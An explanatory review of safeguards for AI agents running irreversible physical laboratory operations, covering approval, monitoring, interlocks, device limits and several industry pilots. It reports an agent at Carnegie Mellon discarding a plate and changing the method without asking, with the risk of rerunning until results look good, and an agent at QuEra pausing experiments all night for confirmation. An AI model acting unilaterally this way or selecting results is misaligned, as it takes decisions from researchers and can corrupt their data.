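# Safeguards for AI agents that carry out irreversible physical operations

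## What changes when an AI agent's action is physical?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and adapting as it goes, with little or no human oversight. That is roughly the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI. Most agents work on files, websites and code, but some now also run equipment such as pipetting robots, X-ray instruments, chemical reactors and robot arms. Safeguards for these agents are measures that keep a wrong command from spoiling a sample, breaking a machine or hurting someone. Some come from research on software agents, while others are much older and come from chemical plants and factory robotics.

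An AI agent acts on the physical world through actuators, devices such as motors, valves and heaters that turn a signal into movement, flow or heat. A command is the message that sets an actuator going. The agent does not have to control the hardware directly. In *PUDA* (2026), a software layer between agents and laboratory equipment, the agent picks a named command and fills in the parameters, and previously reviewed driver code, which the agent cannot rewrite during an experiment, moves the hardware. Some commands carry out a single act, such as dispensing a volume of liquid. Others change a setpoint, a value such as a temperature or flow rate that a controller then works to hold, possibly for hours after the agent has moved on.

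Engineers call the computers and devices that sense or change physical processes operational technology. In the 2023 security guide from NIST, the US standards institute, the term includes factory controls, building automation and transport systems. A self-driving laboratory is one in which software chooses experiments and automated equipment runs them. The idea is decades older than language models. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, trace one kind back to 1982, when a system for separating organic compounds adjusted its own solvent mixture in response to its results. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, says the first AI system to control laboratory equipment directly dates from 1990; the difference probably depends on what counts as AI. Language models have since added planning, tool use and the ability to take instructions in plain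 English. Among the dangers King lists is that a machine's scientific reasoning could lead directly to hazardous physical acts.

### What software safeguards take for granted

Developers of software agents have three relevant safeguards. In monitoring, software or people watch proposed or running actions for signs of danger. In trusted editing, a trusted person or system changes a proposed action before the agent carries it out. In action approval, the agent must wait for a named person or system to permit an action before starting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes similar measures: deployers can watch an agent's inputs, outputs and written reasoning, modify harmful content, and keep a "human in the loop" who reviews and approves actions before execution. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe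 LangChain, a software toolkit in which a reviewer can approve, edit or reject each of an agent's tool calls.

These measures work on software partly because software changes can often be delayed, reversed and fully recorded. A reviewer can usually spend a minute or a day on a proposed code change without anything deteriorating. If a bad change gets through, someone can restore the earlier copy. Casper and Mindermann mention proposals for "undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together. The log of a file edit can contain the edit's entire effect, which gives an investigator nearly all the evidence.

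The difference is a matter of degree. A sent email can't be unsent, and some software decisions come too fast for any person to review, but physical work tends to weaken all of these conditions at once. This also creates a problem for developers. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve themselves, uses a method that depends on generating many candidates and discarding the failures, which stops working when a failure uses up a sample or damages a robot arm. The usual safeguard for software agents is sandboxing, in which developers prevent an agent from directly affecting the outside world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this as effective, except for agents whose job is to act in the world.

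Reviewers also have little time. Tobias and Wahab list a mobile robot chemist that ran 688 experiments in eight days in 2020, or about one every 17 minutes, day and night. Each experiment involved its own dispensing and capping of vials. A person could approve the whole series in advance or check in occasionally, but couldn't realistically read every step with care.

### Three commands, followed through

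An agent might command a liquid handler, a robot that moves measured volumes between containers, to add 50 microliters of an enzyme solution to one well of a 96-well plate, a plastic tray of tiny cups. The log will typically show the time, the volume requested, the source and destination positions, and perhaps a pressure trace from the pipette. If someone put the wrong tube in position A3 that morning, the log will show that the liquid came from A3 but not that the tube was wrong. Tobias and Wahab raise a similar worry about cloud laboratories, which run experiments for distant customers. An error in the code could lead to mislabeled or misloaded materials, and the mixture could give off something noxious.

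Once an agent has dispensed liquid into a well by mistake, nobody can unmix the contents. People can still save the other 95 wells, and they can recover the experiment as a whole if the freezer holds more of the sample. There may be plenty of time to stop the mistake before the command is sent, but there is almost none afterwards, because the dispense takes only about a second. A monitor that catches the mistake after the dispense can still save the next well.

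A chemical synthesis allows more time. The agent sends instructions to charge the flask, heat it, add the second reagent slowly, stir for six hours, cool, and purify. The log records temperatures, pump volumes and stirring speeds, but it includes composition only if an instrument measures it, so every logged value may be on target while the flask holds the wrong compound. Some self-driving laboratories have in-line spectrometers, and their logs record the effect much more completely. The reaction uses up the starting materials, though a chemist can sometimes purify something useful from a failed batch.

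When a synthesis goes wrong, the time available to intervene depends on the kind of failure. The review *Organic Chemistry as a Catalyst for AI Innovation* notes that an agent's wrong decision can waste hours of robotic synthesis time or trigger hazardous conditions. Someone may have most of those hours to notice a wasted run, but there can be far less time to respond to a hazard. For example, a reaction that gives off heat speeds up as it warms, and past some point the cooling can't keep up.

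Even a setpoint change, which looks like the easiest of these to reverse, can have physical effects that remain after the setpoint is restored. Suppose an agent raises a reactor's temperature setpoint from 80 to 95 degrees, and an operator notices and changes it back to 80. The setpoint changes at once, but the vessel cools only as fast as its mass and cooling system allow. Whatever formed at 95 degrees stays formed, and any gas that escaped through a vent is outside. The log contains both setpoints, with times, and the sensor readings that followed, but those readings give the temperature only at the sensor, which may differ from the temperature elsewhere in the vessel.

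The time operators have to act depends on the chemistry and the size of the equipment. Tobias and Wahab describe a 2007 system in which an algorithm controlled the flow rates and temperature of a microreactor on a chip, using the fluorescence of the cadmium selenide nanoparticles it made to choose the next settings. A poor setting on a chip wastes a little solution, and a correction takes effect quickly. The same kind of command to a production vessel affects far more material. A large vessel warms slowly, which gives operators some time at first, but it cools just as slowly, which delays later corrections.

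A monitor that reads only the log will miss anything the log doesn't record. A person in the room might smell solvent or see a wrong label, which is why Tobias and Wahab think timely intervention is less likely in a remote cloud laboratory than in a traditional one.

### Kinds and degrees of irreversibility

An irreversible operation is a physical act whose effects nobody can restore to the earlier state, or only at great cost. The effects fall into five rough kinds:

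- **Used-up material.** Reagents react, and samples run out. This is the commonest kind and usually the cheapest.
- **Contamination.** A dirty pipette tip carries one sample into another, or into the stock bottle that supplies every later sample. Living organisms are the bad case. Tobias and Wahab point out that small quantities limit most chemical accidents in self-driving laboratories but may not limit the release of a pathogen, because a pathogen multiplies.
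- **Released heat or gas.** Toxic emissions, fires and explosions are the main risks they name for chemistry and materials science.
- **Damaged equipment.** A robot drives its arm into a rack, or an overfilled container leaks into an instrument. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) lists collision and cross-contamination together as possible results of a badly planned robot movement, so one mistake can land in more than one of these groups.
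- **Injury.** A moving arm, a burn, a toxic vapor.

The words "or only at great cost" matter a lot in that definition. Dispensing 50 microliters of salt solution from a full bottle is physically irreversible, but the loss is trivial. The same movement, with the same log entry, destroys something irreplaceable if the liquid is the last of a patient's biopsy. A bent gripper can be replaced with some money and maybe a week's wait, while an injured eye may never recover. The degree of irreversibility depends heavily on how much material is left in storage and what a replacement would cost, and the command includes neither piece of information.

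Casper and Mindermann want human oversight to match the risk and reversibility of each action, and a Singapore government framework they cite names irreversible actions among the triggers for human approval. To apply this sensible rule, a laboratory needs more than a list of command names. Someone also has to supply the stock levels and replacement costs and keep them current.

It is less clear how bad the worst outcomes might be. In *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories*, Leong and colleagues (2024) compare these laboratories with self-driving cars and other autonomous technologies. They say possible accidents range from near-misses to catastrophic failures, and they argue that safety must become a leading research priority as the laboratories take on more kinds of chemistry. Tobias and Wahab are more optimistic, judging the safety and security problems surmountable if the field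 acts early, people stay accountable for what the laboratories do, and cybersecurity is strong. The two views are compatible because Tobias and Wahab's optimism depends on laboratories taking those precautions.

Counts of actual accidents would help, but they are hard to find. The American Chemical Society's Division of Chemical Health and Safety acknowledged in *laboratory lessons learned* (2020) that no one knows how often incidents happen in laboratories, automated or not. Near-misses could provide some evidence. The University of California, Santa Barbara's *Close Call/Near Miss Reporting* lists equipment failures and unexpected reactions as examples of events that could have escalated into accidents. Automated equipment may already be recording many such events that no one reports.

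### Stopping, undoing and measuring

Casper and Mindermann define interruptibility as the ability of human operators to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions. They also cite a risk framework in which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI argue that being able to stop an agent is not enough without a way to reverse what it did. Much physical work cannot be reversed, so operators have to rely on stopping the agent in time.

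Stopping a physical operation is also ambiguous. If an agent is running a heated chemical reaction, halting the agent stops new commands, but the heater keeps holding its last setpoint. Cutting power to the heater leaves the liquid hot. Cutting all power also stops the stirrer and the cooling pump, which may have been the only things keeping the reaction under control. Plant engineers therefore plan for a safe state, a condition in which they can leave the equipment without causing harm, and some of the equipment may need to keep running in that state.

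An irreversible loss can be a missed observation. *Big Brains, Tiny Board* (2026) describes an agent-run instrument that watches fruit flies as they turn into pupae. A fly does this once, so a gap in the recording is permanent. The builders wanted a person nearby who could shut the system down, but they also wanted the experiment to survive the loss of the agent. They kept a simple fixed program that continues the critical measurement without the agent and an external signal that alerts someone if the system stops responding. People also kept scoring the flies by hand.

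Physical measurements can consume or damage a sample, so the software rule that reading is generally harmless and writing is not doesn't always apply to them. *From Prompts to Protocols* (2026) presents a laboratory agent that needs the user's explicit approval for operations that change something but runs read-only operations automatically. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which the experimentalist must consent before an agent writes to an instrument. Getting the current reading from a balance is read-only in every sense. A mass spectrometer also returns only data, but it consumes the portion of the sample that it measures, and X-rays can damage the crystal under study. Separating read-only operations from the rest is still a good approach, as long as the people who classify them consider what each operation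 does to the sample.

### People, equipment and the experiment

"Safe" can mean several things in a laboratory, and a safeguard for one of them may do nothing for the others. In *Chemist Eye*, Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) aim to protect people. Their cameras monitor for fires, missing protective equipment and workers who may have had an accident. They are especially concerned about fires near mobile robots, whose lithium batteries could make a fire worse. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) is largely about protecting equipment, in this case large shared research instruments, by limiting travel, speed and exposure and banning certain combinations of instrument states. Safety can also mean protecting the validity of the experiment. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* recommends that researchers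 report error rates for each step, what failed and whether the system recovered, and a full record of data and protocol. It covers the safety of people near robots separately.

These aims can conflict. An emergency stop when someone steps close to a robot arm protects that person but may ruin a timed reaction, and any laboratory should accept that loss. It is easier to miss the opposite case, in which the safeguards for people and equipment can all work perfectly while the result is worthless. For example, putting the wrong enzyme in the right well breaks no travel limit and endangers nobody. In a self-driving laboratory, such an error affects later work because the software uses each result to choose the next experiment. Tobias and Wahab expect these systems to run for weeks at a time, so many later experiments may rest on that one well before anyone checks which enzyme was used.

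## What have AI agents done with real laboratory equipment?

In December 2023, Boiko and colleagues published a *Nature* paper on Coscientist, one of the first language-model agents to run chemistry on real equipment. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 to look up methods, write code for a liquid handler and carry out palladium-catalyzed couplings, a common way of joining two organic molecules. People moved the plates between machines by hand. When its code used the wrong name for a heating module command, Coscientist consulted the documentation and corrected the code. This mistake was easy to fix because the documentation contained the right answer.

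The experiments had become much larger by February 2026, when OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, had designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds. The laboratory ran them on 580 plates. The aim was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells instead of with living cells. The best recipes cut the cost of the test protein by about 40%. Software checked beforehand that the robots could physically carry out each design, but this did not screen out pointless experiments. People still prepared and loaded the reagents, and they improved the protocol along the way. A bad mixture wasted only one tiny reaction, so the project could tolerate thousands of them. The results are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would handle an irreplaceable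 sample.

Each project depended on software written for particular equipment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is trying to replace such software with a common interface. Its partners have published unusually detailed accounts of their attempts to use it.

### A common driver, with limits

Anthropic opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a shared specification for how AI agents find and operate physical devices, on August 27, 2026. MHS began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research center in Virginia. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a "handful" of laboratories and hardware makers had early access, and that MHS works with models from any company.

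The central component is a driver, software that translates between a computer and a device. Every MHS driver has the same few commands. A read command gets a value, such as the current temperature, and a write command sets one. The driver also broadcasts the device's presence on the network in a standard format, so agents and other devices can find it without custom code.

An agent also needs facts that the code doesn't reveal, such as how much a robot arm weighs. Users write these into the driver as plain-language tags, or an agent interviews them about their setup. The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a vendor that limits the speeds and angles at which an agent may move a heavy arm. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic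 previews MHS standard for AI agents that operate machines* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory that caps the strength of a microscope's laser because too much light can damage the sample.

QuEra, a quantum computing company, reports in *Holding the Light* (2026), an account of its own pilot, that MHS enforces these limits at the hardware interface, independently of the model. An agent that misunderstands its task therefore can't push a setting past its limit. This is probably the design's most valuable safety property, but it depends on someone having declared the right limit. For example, a cap on laser strength won't prevent many permitted exposures from slowly bleaching a sample unless someone also limits the total exposure.

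An agent can send commands one at a time or chain them into a script. Anthropic describes Claude nudging a laser, checking through a camera where the beam had moved, and repeating this until it understood how the nudges moved the beam. Claude then wrote a script that aligns the laser with a single command and no model involved. Scripts are useful for long jobs and for operations that go faster than a model can reason. They also help with safety, because a person can read and test a script before relying on it, which isn't possible with decisions an agent hasn't made yet. But a script can respond only to conditions its author anticipated.

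At least one attempt at a common language for instruments came before MHS. noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, a technology company's review of the partner accounts, lists SiLA 2, an open laboratory standard that has existed since 2018. In noze's view, MHS adds a device description that is meant for a model to read and includes physical constraints and safety limits. As of August 29, 2026, Anthropic had not published the specification, and there was no compliance test suite or written security model. Outsiders could see that the limits worked in some demonstrations but couldn't check how. The legal status of the limits may also change when new EU machinery rules covering AI-based safety functions apply from January 20, 2027. TNW argues that a file restricting a robot arm's speed performs a safety function.

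### Foam

Genentech, a biotechnology company, used MHS to automate the BCA assay, a routine test of how much protein a sample contains. The work requires a liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader, which measures light from each well. According to noze's summary of Genentech's account, Claude had to find good pipetting speeds for water and for a solution of bovine serum albumin, a common test protein. It compared its transfers with an expert's transfer on the same plate. Claude settled on about 140 microliters per second for water and 10 for the thicker protein solution, and Genentech's automation experts found both values reasonable. The remaining error was about 11 times larger for the protein solution than for water. Claude recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip or misdetected the liquid.

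Claude did worse with bubbles, which distort the volume a pipette draws up, interfere with the liquid-level sensor and spoil the optical reading. When bubbles caused an error, Claude tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles. Anthropic says Genentech's researchers had to guide Claude to see these errors as physical failures and not software bugs. They told it to move to a clean well and mix less. Claude did so for the rest of the run, and the lesson went into reusable liquid-handling instructions.

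Retrying after a software error is normal and usually harmless, but here each retry made the sample worse. Claude could change the flow rate, the mixing and the choice of well. Device limits would have helped little, because they allow liquid to be drawn up again at a permitted speed. The safeguard that worked was a person who knew how protein solutions behave. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D*, also reports that human experts had to intervene. TNW relays a more impressive story from the same company, in which a scientist sent Claude an experiment as a PDF and Claude ran it autonomously. Both accounts can be true, since a run can go well when no foam forms. We can't tell from either whether Claude would recognize a different physical fault, such as a clogged tip or an evaporating sample, before someone explained it.

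Better sensors may help. Tetsuwan Scientific, which makes software for automated biology laboratories, had a camera on a tube of reagents during a test for pollution in a California creek. According to noze, when the camera detected bubbles, the system looked for other connected devices and sent a Slack message proposing a gentle spin in a centrifuge. The system had direct evidence of the bubbles, whereas Claude, at Genentech, had to infer the cause of a problem from an error code.

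### Repeating a run and stopping one

At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent threw away a plate and changed the experiment without asking anyone. The researchers had connected a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and several cameras, which ran on three computers with incompatible software. The plate reader had no programming interface, so its driver had to use the on-screen controls. noze estimates that the whole setup took about eight hours of work, compared with the several weeks a vendor would normally need.

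Before the experiment, the team deliberately created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before any device moved. The checks acted as interlocks, which are devices or circuits that prevent or stop an operation when a stated condition is not met. This was the most direct safety test in any of the pilots, but all six faults were present from the start. The test did not include harder problems, such as a plate slipping out of the gripper halfway across the bench or a correctly positioned plate with the wrong contents.

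The agent then ran a dose-response experiment, which measures how a signal changes across increasingly dilute samples. The first run started at 200 micrograms per milliliter. The signal stopped rising at high concentrations, and the fitted curve had an R² below 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. The agent discarded the plate, lowered the top concentration to 100 micrograms per milliliter, ran a fresh plate and accepted the result.

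An experienced chemist would probably have done the same, but the agent had decided to use up more material and change the method, and device limits don't cover either decision. The material was cheap in this case because a dye was standing in for a drug, according to *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, a blog post about the pilots. If the plate had held patient samples, the same choice could have destroyed something irreplaceable while every instrument stayed within its range. An agent that is allowed to rerun an experiment until the curve looks good can also end up selecting its results. Saturation was a sound reason to reject the first run, but a laboratory would want the agent to keep the rejected data and would want someone to set the rejection criteria beforehand. The pilot didn't test a scarce sample or a case in which rerunning would have been wrong.

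In the University of Washington pilot, a person apparently made the final decision about whether to stop a procedure. Zihao Song, a doctoral student, connected six instruments and wrote their drivers in under a week. One use was quantitative PCR (qPCR), which copies a chosen piece of DNA through repeated cycles of heating and cooling while a sensor tracks the amount. Anthropic describes an agent that watches the resulting curve and halts the procedure at the right moment. *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?* gives a fuller version, in which the agent recognizes the pattern and asks the researcher whether to stop. If the researcher says yes, the agent ends the cycling and holds the instrument at 4 °C.

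That hold is a good example of a safe state, since DNA keeps well in the cold. Stopping too early is also easier to correct than stopping too late, because a researcher can usually add cycles but can't remove them, and too many can distort a sample meant for further use. If the cycling continues while the agent waits for an answer, a slow reply has the same effect as refusing to stop. Anthropic gives no figures on how often the agent picked the right moment or how quickly people answered. Song also linked a robot arm and a liquid handler so that they could pass plates without colliding, again with no published failure rate.

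### A laser that could fail cheaply

QuEra, which builds quantum computers from single atoms, ran the pilot with the most data. Its machines control the atoms with lasers that must hold a very precise frequency, and feedback circuits keep each laser "locked" to it. Vibration or a change in temperature can break the lock. A large disturbance can also push the laser into a neighboring stable state, called a mode, where it looks locked but has the wrong frequency. An expert needs 5 to 10 minutes to return the laser to the correct frequency, sometimes after driving to the laboratory in the middle of the night.

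QuEra had a hand-written recovery script that worked 58% of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt, according to noze, which cites the partner account on Anthropic's site. QuEra then gave the problem to Claude on a dedicated testbed with roughly $0.7 million of equipment. Four separate instances of Claude divided the work. One proposed an improvement, one wrote it into the script, one ran the script on the real laser, and one read the log and decided what to change. The loop ran hundreds of times overnight.

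The resulting script is a decision tree. It reads the instruments, identifies the type of disturbance and adjusts only the controls that matter for it. It reports success only if one measurement confirms that the laser is locked and another confirms that the wavelength is right. The wavelength measurement prevents the script from reporting success when the laser is locked in the wrong mode. A similar check on the contents of a flask would solve many of the problems with laboratory logs, but composition is much harder to measure than wavelength.

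In the validation test, QuEra induced seven types of disturbance 100 times each. The script restored the lock on target in 695 of the 700 trials (99.3%), taking between 1 and 14 seconds. All five failures had the same cause, which was the condition of the equipment, and the script reported none of them as a success. During the pilot, in a room where people were walking around, the laser jumped to a wrong mode 43 times on its own and recovered automatically every time. The finished script does not run an AI model.

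According to a press release from QuEra (2026), engineers defined the agent's task, checked each step of its work and chose the standard for success, while the agent worked continuously, including overnight. The engineers presumably reviewed the night's work the next day. This review can catch a bad script before anyone depends on it, but it comes too late to stop a bad command from reaching the laser. At night, the device limits, interlocks and emergency stops provided the protection. Daytime supervision also mattered, as the laser specialist Evgeny Ostroumov more than once stopped the agent from spending effort on something that looked right but wasn't.

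Claude also imposed a form of action approval on itself. According to noze, it often waited for a person's confirmation before doing anything it judged even slightly risky, which left some experiments paused all night. QuEra's team preferred this to an agent with too little caution. Relying on this behavior elsewhere would be a mistake, though, because an agent asks only about the risks it recognizes. At Genentech, Claude didn't recognize the risk of trying again in the same well.

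QuEra next had Claude tune the lock by adjusting 12 feedback settings that affect one another. Over roughly 12,500 evaluations, the system detected and reversed every setting that broke the lock, and none made the laser change modes. With the final settings, the lock held for about 19 hours without a break, compared with the roughly 30 breaks the team would have expected at the earlier rate of 1.6 an hour. Measured on a separate instrument that the agent couldn't influence, its tuning matched a specialist's across most of the range and removed a source of noise that the specialist had missed. Unlike the recovery script, this tuning process still involves the model.

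All of this depended on Claude being able to fail hundreds of times and learn from each attempt. It could do so because a lost lock on a testbed wastes a few seconds and doesn't damage the laser. An agent can't learn to handle a patient's last biopsy through repeated failure. Even for lasers, QuEra has not yet put the script on its live machines, and noze reports that Claude couldn't diagnose faults in the physical hardware when they occurred.

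### From a demonstration to routine use

The pilots show that agents can do these tasks, but how often they would succeed in an ordinary laboratory is much less certain. Anthropic and its partners chose the tasks, the equipment and which results to publish, and most of them have something to sell. The unflattering facts they published, such as the foam and the paused nights, are easier to trust because nobody had a commercial reason to invent them. The baselines deserve more caution. QuEra says that four specialists spent two to three weeks on the old recovery script, while noze, citing the partner account, says several months, so estimates of how much work the agent saved differ widely.

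Only QuEra reports enough trials to estimate a success rate. If its 700 trials were independent, the true rate on that testbed would probably be between 98.3% and 99.7%. They weren't fully independent, because one equipment condition caused all five failures. The script's success rate on another machine therefore depends largely on how often that condition arises there, which more trials on the same bench wouldn't show. The 43 natural mode jumps are closer to real use, and the script succeeded on all of them, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 7%.

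Carnegie Mellon's six blocked faults are even weaker evidence, because a system that missed one fault in three would still block six in a row about 9% of the time. The team also chose the faults, so the test covered only faults it had thought of. The Ginkgo project was much larger, with 36,000 reaction mixtures, but that figure doesn't show how many errors occurred or how often someone had to step in.

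Whether a success rate is good enough depends on how much harm a failure does. A script that succeeds 99.3% of the time and runs 20 times a day fails about once a week. For QuEra's laser, each failure might take up a few minutes of an expert's time. The same rate would be unacceptable for a step that uses up the only sample or could hurt someone.

Better evidence would include every run a laboratory attempted, even the abandoned ones, along with each human intervention and the reason for it. It would come from months of ordinary work in laboratories that the developer didn't select. Anthropic may provide some of this evidence, since it plans to build more safety evaluations with its partners and to release findings from the preview when it makes MHS open source. MBF Bioscience, which makes widely used microscope software, is still testing how agents operate that software within the declared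 limits. For now, Anthropic says Claude's spatial and physical reasoning requires expert oversight.

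## What can be checked before a command reaches the equipment?

A wrong command is best caught before any equipment moves. Laboratory software can check that a request has the right format and units, that its method is on a permitted list, that its values are within fixed limits and that the equipment is free. It can also check for materials that shouldn't mix and simulate the whole procedure on a digital twin, a software model of the equipment. Published systems combine these checks in different ways. Format and range checks are fast and predictable because they need only the command and a set of rules. Compatibility checks and simulations also need accurate information about what is in the laboratory, which is much harder to get.

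### Checks on the command itself

A language model can write a correctly formatted command that asks for something absurd, such as a negative exposure time. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) describes a way to stop such commands. Every electron microscope command has a schema, a formal list of its arguments with their types, units and allowed ranges. When the researchers told an agent to tilt the microscope's stage to 95 degrees, the software rejected the command because the limit was 80. It reported the faulty value and sent nothing to the microscope, and the agent suggested an angle within the range.

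The refusal doesn't depend on how the model words its request, which is an advantage over relying on instructions to the model. But the study used only a simulated microscope, and dos Reis and Dravid call the result "bounded execution", not safety. Their schema allows exposures of up to 60 seconds, which some samples might not survive. The schema also can't detect when an agent uses the wrong unit. If an agent means 80 degrees Fahrenheit and the field expects Celsius, 80 may well be in range.

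Some systems help the agent correct its errors. The laboratory agent in *From Prompts to Protocols* receives all the errors in a protocol at once, then revises and resubmits it until it passes or the agent runs out of steps. This saves time, but revising until the check passes may produce a protocol that doesn't do what the scientist wanted.

A list of permitted methods is stricter than a schema. A method here is a saved set of instrument settings, such as solvents, flow rate and timing. The list stops an agent from inventing a method or altering an approved one. It also protects the data, because results from different methods may not be comparable. But it won't stop an agent from applying an approved method to the wrong sample.

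Numerical limits have a similar weakness, because whether a value is safe depends on the condition of the equipment. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulate a chemical plant in which an agent may set the reactor pressure anywhere from 2.5 to 3.4 bar. They warn that staying within such ranges doesn't guarantee a safe outcome. One simulated fault makes the pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low. An ordinary setpoint of 3.0 bar would still pass the range check, but the controller would push the true pressure toward 4.2 bar, above the 4.0 bar at which the plant's first high-pressure protection acts.

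Availability checks confirm that an instrument is working, that nobody else is using it and that its queue has room. They prevent conflicts between two users or programs, but the result can go out of date before the command is sent. One remedy is to reserve the instrument first. Another is to check again at the last moment, as Google's laboratory twin VERID does. An available instrument may still be dirty or badly calibrated.

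Checks for material compatibility have the least evidence to support them. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, which introduces VERID, describes rules that reject hazardous combinations of reagents, but all of its experiments used food dye and water, so they did not test those rules. A compatibility check also relies on the names in the inventory. If a bottle has the wrong label, the software will check the wrong chemical, even if its rules are correct.

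"Validated" can mean different things. *LabCompiler* (2026), a system that turns written protocols into instructions for people and machines, distinguishes levels of validation. It always checks an automated step against the device's abilities and the layout, and it also simulates the step if the device has a simulator. Without a simulator, a step can pass every available check even though nobody has rehearsed it.

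### The Toronto campaign

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, November 2026), a paper from the University of Toronto, gives an unusually full record of such checks on a real instrument. An agent ran a liquid chromatography-mass spectrometry (LC-MS) instrument, which separates the components of a mixture and then identifies them largely by mass. The team wanted to know which of six oxidant systems, at which dose, produced the most of a particular azo dye. People prepared 28 small reactions and controls by hand on one plate. The agent chose the order of the measurements, interpreted the results and decided which wells to repeat.

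A researcher first approved the campaign limits, which are the methods, samples, quantities and budget for a series of experiments. Here the limits covered the objective, measure of success, instrument method, injection volume, number of injections and permitted wells. The researcher also had to turn on a separate switch before the agent could act. The agent then needed no approval for individual injections, so the researcher didn't face a long series of requests, which people tend to approve out of habit. The longest stretch without a message from the researcher was nearly eight and a half hours, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analyzed 16 results.

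Software checked every submission in sequence:

1. The agent's server checked the arguments, the emergency stop, the researcher's switch, the campaign limits and the method.
2. The database service confirmed that the user had access to the project and that the sample existed.
3. A service on the instrument's own computer reserved the instrument and checked the method list, the queue and the instrument's state.
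4. After submission, the software polled the instrument at once to catch a failed launch.

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign room, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason | Count | What the check prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Agent execution was switched off | 1 | An injection before the researcher had enabled the agent |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | A second set of limits on the same experiment |
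| Another session had the instrument | 2 | Submissions competing for the instrument |
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | A runaway loop of resubmissions |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Spending the budget twice on one well |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 | Exceeding the queue's limit of 20 runs |

The software refused 10 of the agent's attempts to submit a well and accepted 31, so it turned back roughly one submission in four. The overall refusal rate, 12 of 465 calls or under 3%, understates how often the checks mattered, because many of the calls only read records or analyzed data. All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes, and there were none during the long unattended stretch that followed. After the team had exported the log, the instrument service refused one more request because someone was operating the instrument directly.

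The 12 requests were mistakes of order, duplication and timing. None was dangerous, and catching them mostly saved instrument time. The agent never asked for an unapproved method or exceeded the injection budget, so the physical campaign gives little evidence about how well the checks for those two errors work.

The checks also let through at least two measurements that gave no usable data. These were of wells B2 and C4, where the sample transfer had probably failed during preparation. The database service had confirmed only that both samples had records. The agent recognized the problem from the results, after the instrument had run the measurements.

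### What the Toronto checks left open

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the campaign budget changed outside the approval step. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went straight into the campaign record. This did little harm, because the researcher wanted the change and the campaign used exactly 20 injections, which the original limit would have allowed. But the software checked every later request against the edited record, so it would have enforced a mistaken or malicious edit too. The budget also left out 12 injections made outside the campaign, most of them before it was approved.

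The emergency stop is designed to block new submissions and keep the agent from resuming until someone releases it, but not to interrupt an injection already under way. Nobody used it or the ordinary stop button during the physical campaign, so the campaign doesn't show whether the emergency stop works when something goes wrong.

The third limitation, probably the most serious for other laboratories, is that the checks controlled which requests reached the instrument but did not assess whether the experiment was chemically hazardous. The agent proposed the reactions, including some with potassium permanganate, a strong oxidant. Experimental chemists reviewed the design, and people mixed the reagents. In a laboratory where the agent also controlled the mixing, these checks could pass a hazardous reaction as long as its method, wells and quantities were on the approved list. Liu and colleagues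 suggest adding a separate chemical-safety agent to assess hazards before a person approves the limits.

The size of a budget can matter even if the agent never exceeds it. The team replayed the stored measurements in 23 simulated campaigns, with budgets from 1 to 28 injections. With a small budget, the agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. When it had enough injections for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in sequence and reached the best one at the 21st. Only one campaign had that budget, so this may be chance. If the pattern holds, an agent with a large budget can use up scarce material without breaking any rule.

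### Why a valid command can be unsafe

A command can be correct as code and still be dangerous to carry out. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, calls this the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". In the framework's main example, an agent asks to add a catalyst all at once so that a reaction will finish quickly. The catalyst could be on the permitted list, the volume within range and the pump free, but adding it all at once would make the reaction release heat faster than the cooling system could remove it.

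To find such errors, the framework treats each physical operation somewhat like a bank transfer, which should either go through completely or not start. When the agent requests an operation, the software locks the necessary equipment, reads the sensors, simulates the operation, and checks the simulated result against the safety limits. The equipment acts only after these steps, and the software then confirms that the outcome matches the intended one.

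Let *x* stand for the state of the laboratory, including its temperatures, pressures, positions and stocks. Each limit is a function *c*(*x*) that must not rise above zero. If a vessel must stay at or below 100 °C, the function is its temperature in °C minus 100. The simulation must satisfy every limit throughout, not just at the end, because a reaction can start and finish at safe temperatures but reach a dangerous peak in between.

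In the catalyst example, the simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, and the software rejects the command. The agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the software accepts this. *Safe-SDL* presents this as a documented intervention but gives no measured data for it and leaves deployment results to future versions. The example explains the idea well but doesn't show how often the method works.

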